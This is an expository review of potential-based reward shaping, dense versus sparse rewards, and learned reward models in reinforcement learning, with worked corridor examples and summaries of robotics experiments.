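# Whether dense learned rewards predict how good the trained policy will be

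## When reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. The task reward, which defines what the designer wants, is often sparse: 1 for success and 0 on every other step. An agent that begins with random behaviour may then act for a very long time without any sign of which actions help. Reward shaping adds a further reward, usually a bonus for apparent progress, to speed up learning. The agent then maximises the sum of the two rewards, and the policy that collects the largest sum may do the task badly.

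Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar case in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

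The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small numerical version of the bicycle example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. If later rewards are not discounted, the agent can repeat this until it has earned far more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without any bonus.

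### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state of the environment. Let γ be the discount factor, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. On each move from state s to state s′, add to the task reward

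F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and let G be the discounted total of task reward along the way. Step t adds +γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) to that total. The next step adds −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), which removes it again. Only the two ends of the chain survive, and the shaped total is

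G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the other term vanishes if the process runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward.) The shaped return is then G minus a constant.

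Shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and the difference in return between any two of them. A policy whose regret, its shortfall from the best available policy, is 0.1 under the task reward also has a regret of 0.1 under the shaped reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) explain this consequence for near-optimal policies and trace the idea back to a 1975 result by Porteus, who called it the transformation method. Because potential shaping doesn't change how policies compare, some measures of distance between reward functions ignore it.

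### A corridor with five states

A corridor has states 0 to 4. The agent moves one state left or right at each step, γ is 0.9, and entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A designer adds a closeness bonus of s′/4 for entering state s′.

From state 3 the agent can finish at once and earn 1 + 1 = 2. It can also step back to state 2 for a bonus of 0.5, return to state 3 for 0.75, and go on like this for ever. That earns

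(0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.81) = 1.175 / 0.19 ≈ 6.18.

The bonus grows with every state nearer the goal, and the agent still does best by never arriving.

The designer can instead use the same closeness scores as a potential, with Φ(s) = s/4 in states 0 to 3 and Φ(4) = 0 because the episode ends there. Finishing from state 3 earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 = 0.25. Stepping back to state 2 earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.3, and returning earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. Moving between states 3 and 2 forever therefore has a discounted return of (−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.175) / 0.19 = −0.75. Finishing earns exactly 1 more than that, the same difference as under the task reward alone.

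| Reward used in training | Finish from state 3 | Shuttle between 2 and 3 for ever | Lead of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task reward plus closeness bonus | 2 | 6.18 | −4.18 |
| Task reward plus closeness as a potential | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Closeness as a potential, without the task reward | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

### Why the potential must be 0 where an episode ends

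When an episode stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero, and the agent's actions determine sₙ. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the best policy, using an example with two exits. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000; the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

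The same failure can occur in the corridor with a single exit. Suppose a model sets the goal's potential to −2 and the designer leaves it there. Finishing from state 3 then earns 1 − 1.8 − 0.75 = −1.55, which is worse than the −0.75 for shuttling.

Setting Φ(sₙ) = 0 removes the leftover term. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential the agent had built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward itself to zero on the final step, but found that this only moves the problem to the states just before the exits.

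A time limit also counts as an ending. Suppose the episode reaches its time limit after two steps, when the shuttling agent is back in state 3. If the potential is set to 0 at the cut-off, the agent has earned −0.3 + 0.9 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.75, the same as in the endless case. If the designer leaves Φ(3) at 0.75, the agent has earned about −0.14. The extra 0.61 is a reward for being near the goal when time ran out. State 3 can keep its ordinary potential in any episode that continues past it. This correction is easy to forget in robot training, where many episodes end at the time limit and a progress score is high just short of success.

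### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential form, there is some environment and task reward for which adding it leads to a suboptimal policy. This is because such a reward gives different totals along two courses of action that begin in the same state. One can then choose a task reward that makes the course with the smaller added total slightly better, and the added reward will make the other course score higher.

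A bonus that is not a difference of potentials can still be harmless in some environments. In the corridor, the designer can multiply the closeness bonus by a weight c. Finishing from state 3 then earns 1 + c and shuttling earns 6.18c, so the bonus is harmless as long as c stays below about 0.19. But the designer has to know the corridor to find that limit. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.016.

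The original converse assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues weakened this assumption considerably. For example, the designer may know that the environment is a grid in which nothing jumps between distant squares, and be unsure only about where the walls are. Potential shaping is still the only addition to the reward that is safe across all the remaining possibilities, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions leading to each.

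In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies of one fully specified task. This set is wider than potential shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that the converse does not mean every useful shaping signal must have the potential form.

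### A learned potential and a learned reward

The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate, which matters when Φ comes from a trained model. Suppose a model misjudges the corridor and scores state 2 at 0.9 and state 3 at 0.1. If these scores are added to the true task reward as a potential, the return from state 3 is 0.9 for finishing and −0.1 for shuttling. Finishing still leads by 1, as it does for any Φ. If the designer instead adds the same scores as a bonus for entering each state, shuttling returns (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 5.21, while finishing returns at most 2 (with the goal scored at 1). The model's errors therefore change which policy is best when its scores are used as bonuses, whereas the same errors in a potential can slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged.

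Recent systems rely on this guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a model trained on images and text, and notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, provided terminal states have potential 0. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) adds a potential to a sparse success bonus and uses the equations for optimal values to prove again that the best policy is unchanged. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a frozen model predicts how far a robot's task has advanced, and the robot receives the environment's reward plus the discounted change in that prediction. *Event2Reward* still calls for the prediction to fall when the robot undoes earlier work, because a model that misses the setback would reward the actions that caused it. Since the task reward is also present,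 this error could slow learning but would not change the best policy.

However, the task reward must still be present. In the last row of the table, the designer drops it and keeps the potential term with a terminal value of 0, and finishing and shuttling both earn −0.75. Every policy now earns −Φ(s₀), so the reward no longer ranks policies. The preference for finishing came entirely from the task reward. So if a designer uses a learned model because no success signal is available during training, the theorem doesn't help.

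Small changes to the formula matter too. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains progress models for robotic manipulation, analyses the reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. The terms in the discounted sum then no longer cancel. Apart from the terms for the first and last states, the sum equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the potentials of all the states visited, so the agent gains by spending time in states with high potential. The agent hurries to a nearly finished state and stays there, which *Robo-Dopamine* calls the "Semantic Trap".

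However, the proof lets the horizon go to infinity. If an episode ends at success, whether the agent gets trapped depends on the scores. Suppose the only reward in the corridor is the difference without γ. If the model scores the goal at 1, finishing from state 3 earns 0.25 and shuttling earns about −0.13, so the agent finishes. If the model scores the goal at 0.6, below the 0.75 it gives state 3, finishing earns −0.15. Shuttling then earns slightly more, so a single misjudged state near the end is enough to trap the agent.

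Language models that write reward code directly often don't use the form of shaping that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards have no such guarantee, because they omit the discount correction and may include terms such as stagnation penalties. A bonus given once per milestone cannot keep accumulating, but it can still change which route the agent takes. A bonus given on every step can make it worthwhile to delay the end of the episode, as in the corridor.

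### A potential as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained exactly how a potential helps one family of learners even though it does not change what the agent should do. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves the Q-value for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

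Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward in addition to the task reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Given the same sequence of experiences, both make the same changes to their tables at every update. In the corridor, suppose Q₀ is zero everywhere and both learners step from state 2 to state 3. The shaped learner's error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175, all of it from the shaping reward. The other learner receives no reward, but its table already holds 0.75 for state 3 and 0.5 for state 2, so its error is the same. By induction, the tables always differ by Φ(s).

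That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect the choice between them if the learner uses only the gaps between Q-values. Wiewiora calls a policy that chooses this way advantage-based. Advantage-based policies include the common rules of always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking it with occasional random exceptions, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the gaps. The result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from successive value estimates. It requires that Q-values be stored in a table and that the potential stay fixed.

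A potential is a first guess at the values, which experience later corrects, but a poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in goal-reaching tasks, the time to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are below the true ones, and that optimistic initial values keep this time polynomial in deterministic environments.

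### Finite budgets and neural networks

The theorem concerns the best policy, but training stops when the budget ends, which may be before it finds that policy. An ideal potential illustrates this gap. Ng and colleagues suggested V\*, the highest return obtainable from each state. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise name a near-optimal value function as an informative choice. With Φ = V\*, on average where the environment is random, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. It is hard to imagine a function of the state that gives better guidance.

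Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this potential to a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner converged quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or at −1. If the values start too high, the agent must try every action in a state before the optimal one stands out. If they start too low, the first action the agent tries looks good by comparison, so the agent keeps repeating it. All of these runs had the same perfect potential and the same optimal policy, but the policy at the end of training still depended on the initial Q-values, which do not appear in the theorem.

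Müller and Kudenko describe another problem that affects smooth progress scores. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by a small amount δ earns a negative shaping reward if δ is less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the potential is a progress score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, each step adds 0.002. Once progress passes about 0.2, every ordinary step forward earns a negative shaping reward. Standing still earns a slightly more negative one, so the actions are still ranked correctly. But an agent that values untried actions at 0 will prefer them to the correct action once it has tried that action.

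Their remedy adds a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states, which shifts every shaping reward before the last step by a fixed amount and can offset badly chosen initial values. The terminal potential has to stay at 0, so the final step's reward changes by the full constant, which can push the agent towards or away from every ending. They tested the method on grids and, with neural networks, on two standard control problems (balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill).

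Neural networks weaken Wiewiora's equivalence, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The ranking of policies stays the same, even when the network can represent only some of them, since each policy's return still shifts by the same constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient of the average return, so a learner that follows the exact gradient would make the same updates with and without the potential. Any benefit to such learners has to come from estimates that are less noisy or become useful earlier in training. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) sampled rewards that all have the same optimal policy and found that Q-learning still approached it at very different rates.

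### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential often changes during training because its designers keep updating the model. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged if each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent arrives there. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the arrival times at s and s′, and the intermediate potentials still cancel in the discounted sum. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never converge. However, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the initial Q-values, because those values can't include later changes to the potential.

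The condition about arrival times matters in practice. Each step must subtract the same number that the previous step added. If a program updates the model between the two steps and then rescores the old state, the old and new scores do not cancel, and the remainder depends on where the agent went.

Progress models may also take a stretch of video or a history of actions as input, not just the current state. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, provided that episodes end and the potential meets a condition at the boundary. They used this to convert exploration bonuses into potential form. In two small grid environments, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy.

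When the potential depends on the action, the term left over at the start of the sum is Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add it back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) learned such a potential from arbitrary advice, initialised it at zero, and treated that initial zero as the only correction needed. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the correction must instead use the current potential, which is no longer zero once learning has begun. On a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration.

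The corrected version did converge under the bad advice. Under good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all, because the potential had changed since the agent received its shaping rewards, and the newer values counted against the recommended actions. Behboudian and colleagues then proposed using the advice to bias the choice of actions instead of adding it to the reward, and reducing that bias to zero over training. This worked with both kinds of advice. However, they chose how quickly to reduce the bias based on the quality of the advice, removing it after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and after 50 for the good one. A designer with a new learned model would not usually know which adviser it resembles.

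*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports a weaker guarantee for certain shaping rewards whose potential is bounded and only rises during training. For any tolerance ε, there is a training step after which the policy's return under the task reward is within ε of the best, but the guarantee doesn't cover runs that stop before that step.

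## Learning speed and final quality under dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward varies from step to step, so that most actions get distinguishable feedback. Designers choose dense rewards because they expect the agent to learn faster, and often because they also expect a better final policy. But an agent that learns quickly can settle on a mediocre policy, and one that learns slowly can end with a good one. A limited training budget can make slow learning hard to distinguish from a poor final policy, because training may stop before a slow learner has improved much.

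### What a randomly acting agent can find out

Standard algorithms explore largely at random. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked why this works in some environments and fails in others. They took 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games and gridworlds, and computed the exact Q-values of a policy that picks every action at random. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values is optimal. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

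Their measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, builds on this finding. It is defined using a learner that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random behaviour, and compares the average returns. With A actions available at each step, the effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log m / log A that gives this learner at least a 50% chance of finding the optimal policy. The learner needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience to do this in episodes of T steps.

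Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possible actions each, and only one sequence of actions is correct. Under a sparse reward, the agent earns 1 for completing that sequence and 0 otherwise. After a correct first action, random behaviour completes the sequence once in 512 attempts on average, so the agent needs hundreds of attempts to learn which first action is correct. Under a dense reward, the agent earns 1 for each correct action until its first mistake. An attempt then earns at least 1 if its first action is correct and 0 if not, so the agent can identify the correct first action by trying each one once.

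If the designer instead gives all of this dense reward at the end of the episode, each attempt earns the same total, so the effective horizon stays the same. The dense reward helped this learner because partly correct behaviour earned more than wrong behaviour, and it would have helped just as much if it had all come at the end.

Across environments, sample sizes computed from the effective horizon correlate well with the number of steps needed to learn, at 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN (a deep version of Q-learning). The effect of shaping is harder to predict. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 gridworlds, and the predicted change in learning time correlated with the actual change at only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. They also had a complete map of every environment, which the designer of a robot's reward does not have.

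*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous movement. In its model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and gets most of its reward for ending near a target. Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, in units of an effective target size. This size depends on the width of the reward and the agent's exploration. If the penalty for effort is negligible, E shrinks at a rate proportional to E times e^(−E/2). The exponential factor is 0.61 at E = 1 and about 0.0003 at E = 16.

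Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the initial error, and also with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Giving the reward only at the end adds a later, comparatively short phase in which the agent straightens its path. The analysis uses average updates, so it leaves out the noise that long episodes usually add.

### Replacing distant rewards with an estimate

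A dense reward can also spare the agent from looking far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic h, a guess at the optimal values V\*. Potential shaping with a perfect guess makes short-sighted behaviour optimal, but the learner doesn't know this and still tries to work out long-term consequences. They therefore change the discount factor as well as the reward. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains on

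r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount factor λγ.

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. In the five-state corridor from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, V\* is 1 in state 3, 0.9 in state 2 and 0.81 in state 1. With V\* as the heuristic and λ = 0, moving from state 2 to state 3 earns 0.9 and moving back to state 1 earns about 0.73, so the agent goes the right way.

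Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall from the best return in the original task is exactly the sum of regret and bias. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy for the reshaped task, and bias is the loss from solving the reshaped task instead of the original. A lower λ makes regret easier to reduce with a limited budget, but it can raise the bias. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 35ε.

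Whether the model scores a state too high or too low also matters. Suppose it scores state 2 of the corridor at 1.5 and the other states correctly. With λ = 0, stepping back from state 3 earns 1.35 and finishing earns 1, so the agent turns away from the goal. If the model instead scores state 2 at 0.2, an agent in state 3 still finishes, but one in state 1 turns back, because it would have to pass through state 2 to reach the goal. In general, an underestimate adds to the bound on bias only in states along the best policy's route, while an overestimate can add to it in any state the learner visits. The states the learner visits change during training, so a designer cannot easily check them in advance.

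This is why Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic heuristics. Their formal condition is that every state has an action for which r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s) on average over next states, where h is the heuristic. The value function of any policy, even a poor one, meets this condition. A progress model violates it if it scores a near miss as almost finished and no action from that state leads to success.

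The heuristic does not have to come from a good policy. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues compared the value functions of a random policy and a short-sighted one as heuristics. The random policy had a lower return from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as V\*. The agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5 or below when it used the random policy's values, but failed at λ = 0.5 when it used the short-sighted policy's values.

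In practice, they raise λ towards 1 so that the agent finishes training on the original task. They tested this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. On a sparse reaching task, SAC did poorly both alone and with potential shaping, while their method learned much faster using a heuristic based on distance to the goal. Heuristics learned from recorded data also sped up learning on simulated robots that already had dense rewards. But the gain was minor on one robot, and the method may have converged to a worse policy on another.

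In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) use an estimate of V\* to decide where not to explore. They assume that V\* is never more than β times the estimate, which caps the value of every state. Suppose the best return from a fork is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.3 throughout the right-hand branch. If β is 2, nothing on the right can be worth more than 0.6, so the learner soon abandons that branch. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the learner has to keep exploring there. Exploration bonuses shrink with repeated visits, so the learner is still guaranteed to approach the best policy.

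In simulated mazes, the gain was larger when more of the maze could be ruled out. It was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and half of the maze is irrelevant, and much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration already leads the same way. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, particularly where only a few paths led to the goal.

A ceiling that is too high only wastes time, but one that is too low can make the learner discard the best route. In Cheng and colleagues' method, by contrast, overestimates are the greater danger. The same learned score can therefore work well with one algorithm and badly with another, and its average error doesn't show which algorithm it suits.

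### Equally dense rewards that teach at different speeds

Sowerby and colleagues looked for properties that make one reward easier to learn from than another when both have the same best policy. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The other is the subjective discount, the smallest discount factor for which the desired policy is optimal at that factor and at every larger one up to the true discount factor. A low subjective discount means an agent could choose correctly while looking only a short way ahead.

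Even constant rewards can differ in their action gap, which here is the return an agent loses by wasting a step. In a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, an agent at the far end needs 59 steps to reach the goal. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, wasting a step lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.0024. If each step before the goal instead gives a reward of −1, wasting a step adds one more penalty, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The action gap is twenty times as large with the penalty, and Q-learning learned faster.

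Rewarding subgoals did not always help. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and gave it a reward of −0.7, compared with −1 for ordinary states and +1 for the goal. The agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoals. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal were significantly better than equal ones.

These rising rewards came from linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises the action gap at both the true discount factor and a lower one, with all rewards between −1 and 1. With a separate reward for every state, it lowered the subjective discount to 0.21. A second reward, just as dense but with an action gap near 0, led to much slower learning.

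Density alone is therefore a poor predictor of learning speed, even in a chain of 60 states. The program is not practical, however, because it needs the desired policy and the environment's transition probabilities as inputs, and a designer who had both would have little need for reinforcement learning.

### A constant penalty until the goal

The best evidence for sparse rewards comes from *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained SAC to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to a target in three versions of the task. The first gave a penalty proportional to the fingertip's distance from the target, plus a reward of 1 for each step inside the target. The second gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third gave −1 on every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped,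 which ended the episode.

Agents with the distance reward learned fastest and those with the constant penalty slowest, but the finished policies ranked differently. The table gives averages over 30 training runs for each version, with the finished policies tested in episodes of 5,000 steps.

| Measure | Distance reward | 1 inside target, 0 elsewhere | −1 until the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach a large target | 56.9 | 49.6 | 18.5 |
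| Steps to reach a small target | 70.2 | 72.4 | 43.0 |
| Steps spent on a large target | 4,174 | 4,033 | 4,492 |
| Steps spent on a small target | 4,007 | 3,825 | 4,289 |

Vasan and colleagues also scored the policies by the distance reward itself. Even by that measure, the policies trained with the constant penalty did about as well as those trained on the distance reward when the target was large, and better when it was small.

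Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the reward of 1 inside the target is also sparse, and policies trained with it were no better overall than those trained with the distance reward. The constant-penalty version also differed in requiring the agent to come nearly to rest and in ending the episode when it succeeded. The experiment is good evidence for this way of specifying a reaching task, but weaker evidence for sparse rewards in general.

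Vasan and colleagues also offer a test that designers can run before training. They counted how often an untrained, randomly moving policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and found that learning went better where the count was higher. The count depends on the time limit after which the agent is reset. In a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, the count was about 47 with a limit of 10 steps and below 1 with a limit of 5,000.

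They decided that an average of 10 hits was enough. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate roughly one batch in eight includes a success. They then chose time limits that gave about 11 to 19 hits on four real robots: two arms and two small wheeled vehicles. All four learned to reach their targets from camera images, using 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience. On the two arms, policies trained with the constant penalty were only marginally faster than those trained with a dense reward.

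The threshold of 10 applies to one algorithm and batch size, and all the tasks were simple, mostly reaching. No robot trained with a hit count well below the threshold, so the robot experiments tested only one side of the prediction.

### Where sparse rewards fail

Many manipulation tasks would fail that test. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) trained simulated robots to pick up and place objects, turn faucets and open cabinet doors. They divided each task into stages, such as grasping the object and bringing it to its destination. For each stage k, they trained a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past that stage from those that did not. They squashed the classifier's output to between −1 and 1, and the reward for a state in stage k was k plus a third of that value.

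A state in stage 1 can therefore earn at most 1⅓, and a state in stage 2 earns at least 1⅔, so the classifier's mistakes cannot give an earlier stage a higher reward than a later one. If episodes ended at success, the agent could still earn more by delaying success, as in the corridor. Mu and colleagues then used the reward to train new agents on objects that weren't used to learn it. For picking and placing, they learned the reward from 74 objects and trained the new agents on 1,600 others.

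The learned reward matched hand-written dense rewards on the pick-and-place and faucet-turning tasks. A sparser reward that gave only the stage number had limited success within the training budget in all three task families. Two other learned rewards also scored every state but produced no success. One of them was learned entirely from recorded demonstrations, and Mu and colleagues suspect that agents exploited its errors. A single-stage version of their own reward also failed.

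They excluded cabinets with a single door because a robot can open these by kicking the side of the door, and it readily learns to do so from a sparse reward. This is consistent with the goal-hit test.

Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, tested the effects of reward density and reward accuracy separately, using four simulated control tasks and four algorithms. The exact rewards came from the simulator, and the learned rewards came from an image classifier trained on ten demonstrations per task. The learned dense reward rose smoothly with the classifier's estimated probability of success, while the learned sparse reward switched from −1 to 0 when that probability reached 0.5. PPO failed in almost every case, so the last column of the table excludes it.

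| Reward | Average success, four algorithms | Average success without PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dense | 77.0% | 94.4% |
| Exact sparse | 63.3% | 81.6% |
| Learned dense | 56.9% | 73.3% |
| Learned sparse | 49.8% | 63.8% |

Dense rewards did better than sparse ones from the same source, but the learned dense reward did worse than the exact sparse one. On the reaching task, where the arm could hide the target from the camera, the learned dense and learned sparse rewards both averaged 47% without PPO, so the dense one had no advantage. The algorithms are older and the classifier is small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models. Still, when an exact success signal is available, replacing it with a denser but less accurate reward can make the final policy worse.

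More recent comparisons also find that learners do worse with sparse rewards on some robot tasks. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) reports that replacing a sparse reward with negative distance on two arm-reaching tasks reduced a baseline's gap behind a newer method by a factor of 3.6, measured on the original task. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), PPO and SAC never succeeded at a simulated unlocking task, while a method that optimises a graded measure of task satisfaction reached 88% success. That method also trains a population of policies, so the graded signal may not account for the whole difference.

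### What decides the outcome

Whether the starting policy ever reaches the goal explains much of the disagreement. A policy that succeeds once in 100 episodes will almost certainly produce several successes to learn from in a thousand episodes. If it succeeds only once in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that a thousand episodes contain no successes. Every episode then has the same return, so the returns give no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. An arm moving at random often passes through a nearby target, but it will rarely grasp an object, carry it to a point in mid-air and hold it still.

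When the goal is easy enough to reach, a dense reward may speed up learning without improving the final policy. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a chosen orientation using X-ray images. Their dense reward on step t was 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t), where d is the angle to the nearest target, plus 100 on arrival. The sparse version replaced the progress term with −1 per step. The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final performance. The comparison covers five training runs on cubic crystals, whose symmetry provides several targets.

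This dense reward also gives the agent little to gain by not finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent could accumulate progress rewards without limit, but here the divisor √t grows over time, so the progress rewards along any path total at most 100, however often the agent approaches the target and retreats.

It also matters whether the dense term favours different behaviour from the task. Vasan and colleagues' distance reward gave agents credit for being near and inside the target, but not for stopping there, and agents trained on it did poorly when the task required them to stop. A dense reward can also leave a learner stuck in behaviour that scores lower than success would. In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026), a hand-written reward for opening a drawer gave the robot credit for bringing its gripper close to the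 handle. The gripper could end up pressing against the handle from outside, which made the drawer hard to open. Across the 16 tasks in that comparison, agents trained on success rewards alone also struggled, and adding a learned guiding reward made exploration more efficient.

A pretrained starting policy changes the first condition. In language models, for example, *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) found that an all-or-nothing reward did about as well as partial credit with one starting model but much worse with another.

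Dense rewards can still help when the starting policy sometimes succeeds, because the robot may have few practice attempts. *DenseReward* (2026) reports training a real robot on two tasks where its pretrained policy had a low success rate. After about 20 practice attempts at stacking cups, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with a learned dense reward and 60% without it. After about 10 attempts at putting a ball in a basket, the rates were 70% and 40%. With so few attempts, faster learning is enough to produce a better final policy, and the robot trained without the dense reward might have caught up with more practice.

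## How agreement between a learned reward and the task is measured

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy by the task reward. Each test requires a full training run, and a bad result may be due to the learning algorithm instead of the reward. Researchers have therefore developed measures that compare a learned reward with the task reward on recorded behaviour, without training a policy.

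### Ranking accuracy and average error

Ranking accuracy is the standard measure for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs of outputs for the same prompt, drawn from a chosen distribution, that the reward model (the trained model that scores outputs) puts in the same order as the ground truth reward, which is the task reward under another name. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with several worse outputs per example, where the model is correct only if it scores the best output above all the others. With three worse outputs, random guessing achieves 25%, compared with 50% for pairs, so accuracies from different benchmarks aren't always comparable.

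Ranking accuracy needs only preference labels, which people can supply. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a model that gives a good output 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate on that pair as a model that gives them 1 and 0.

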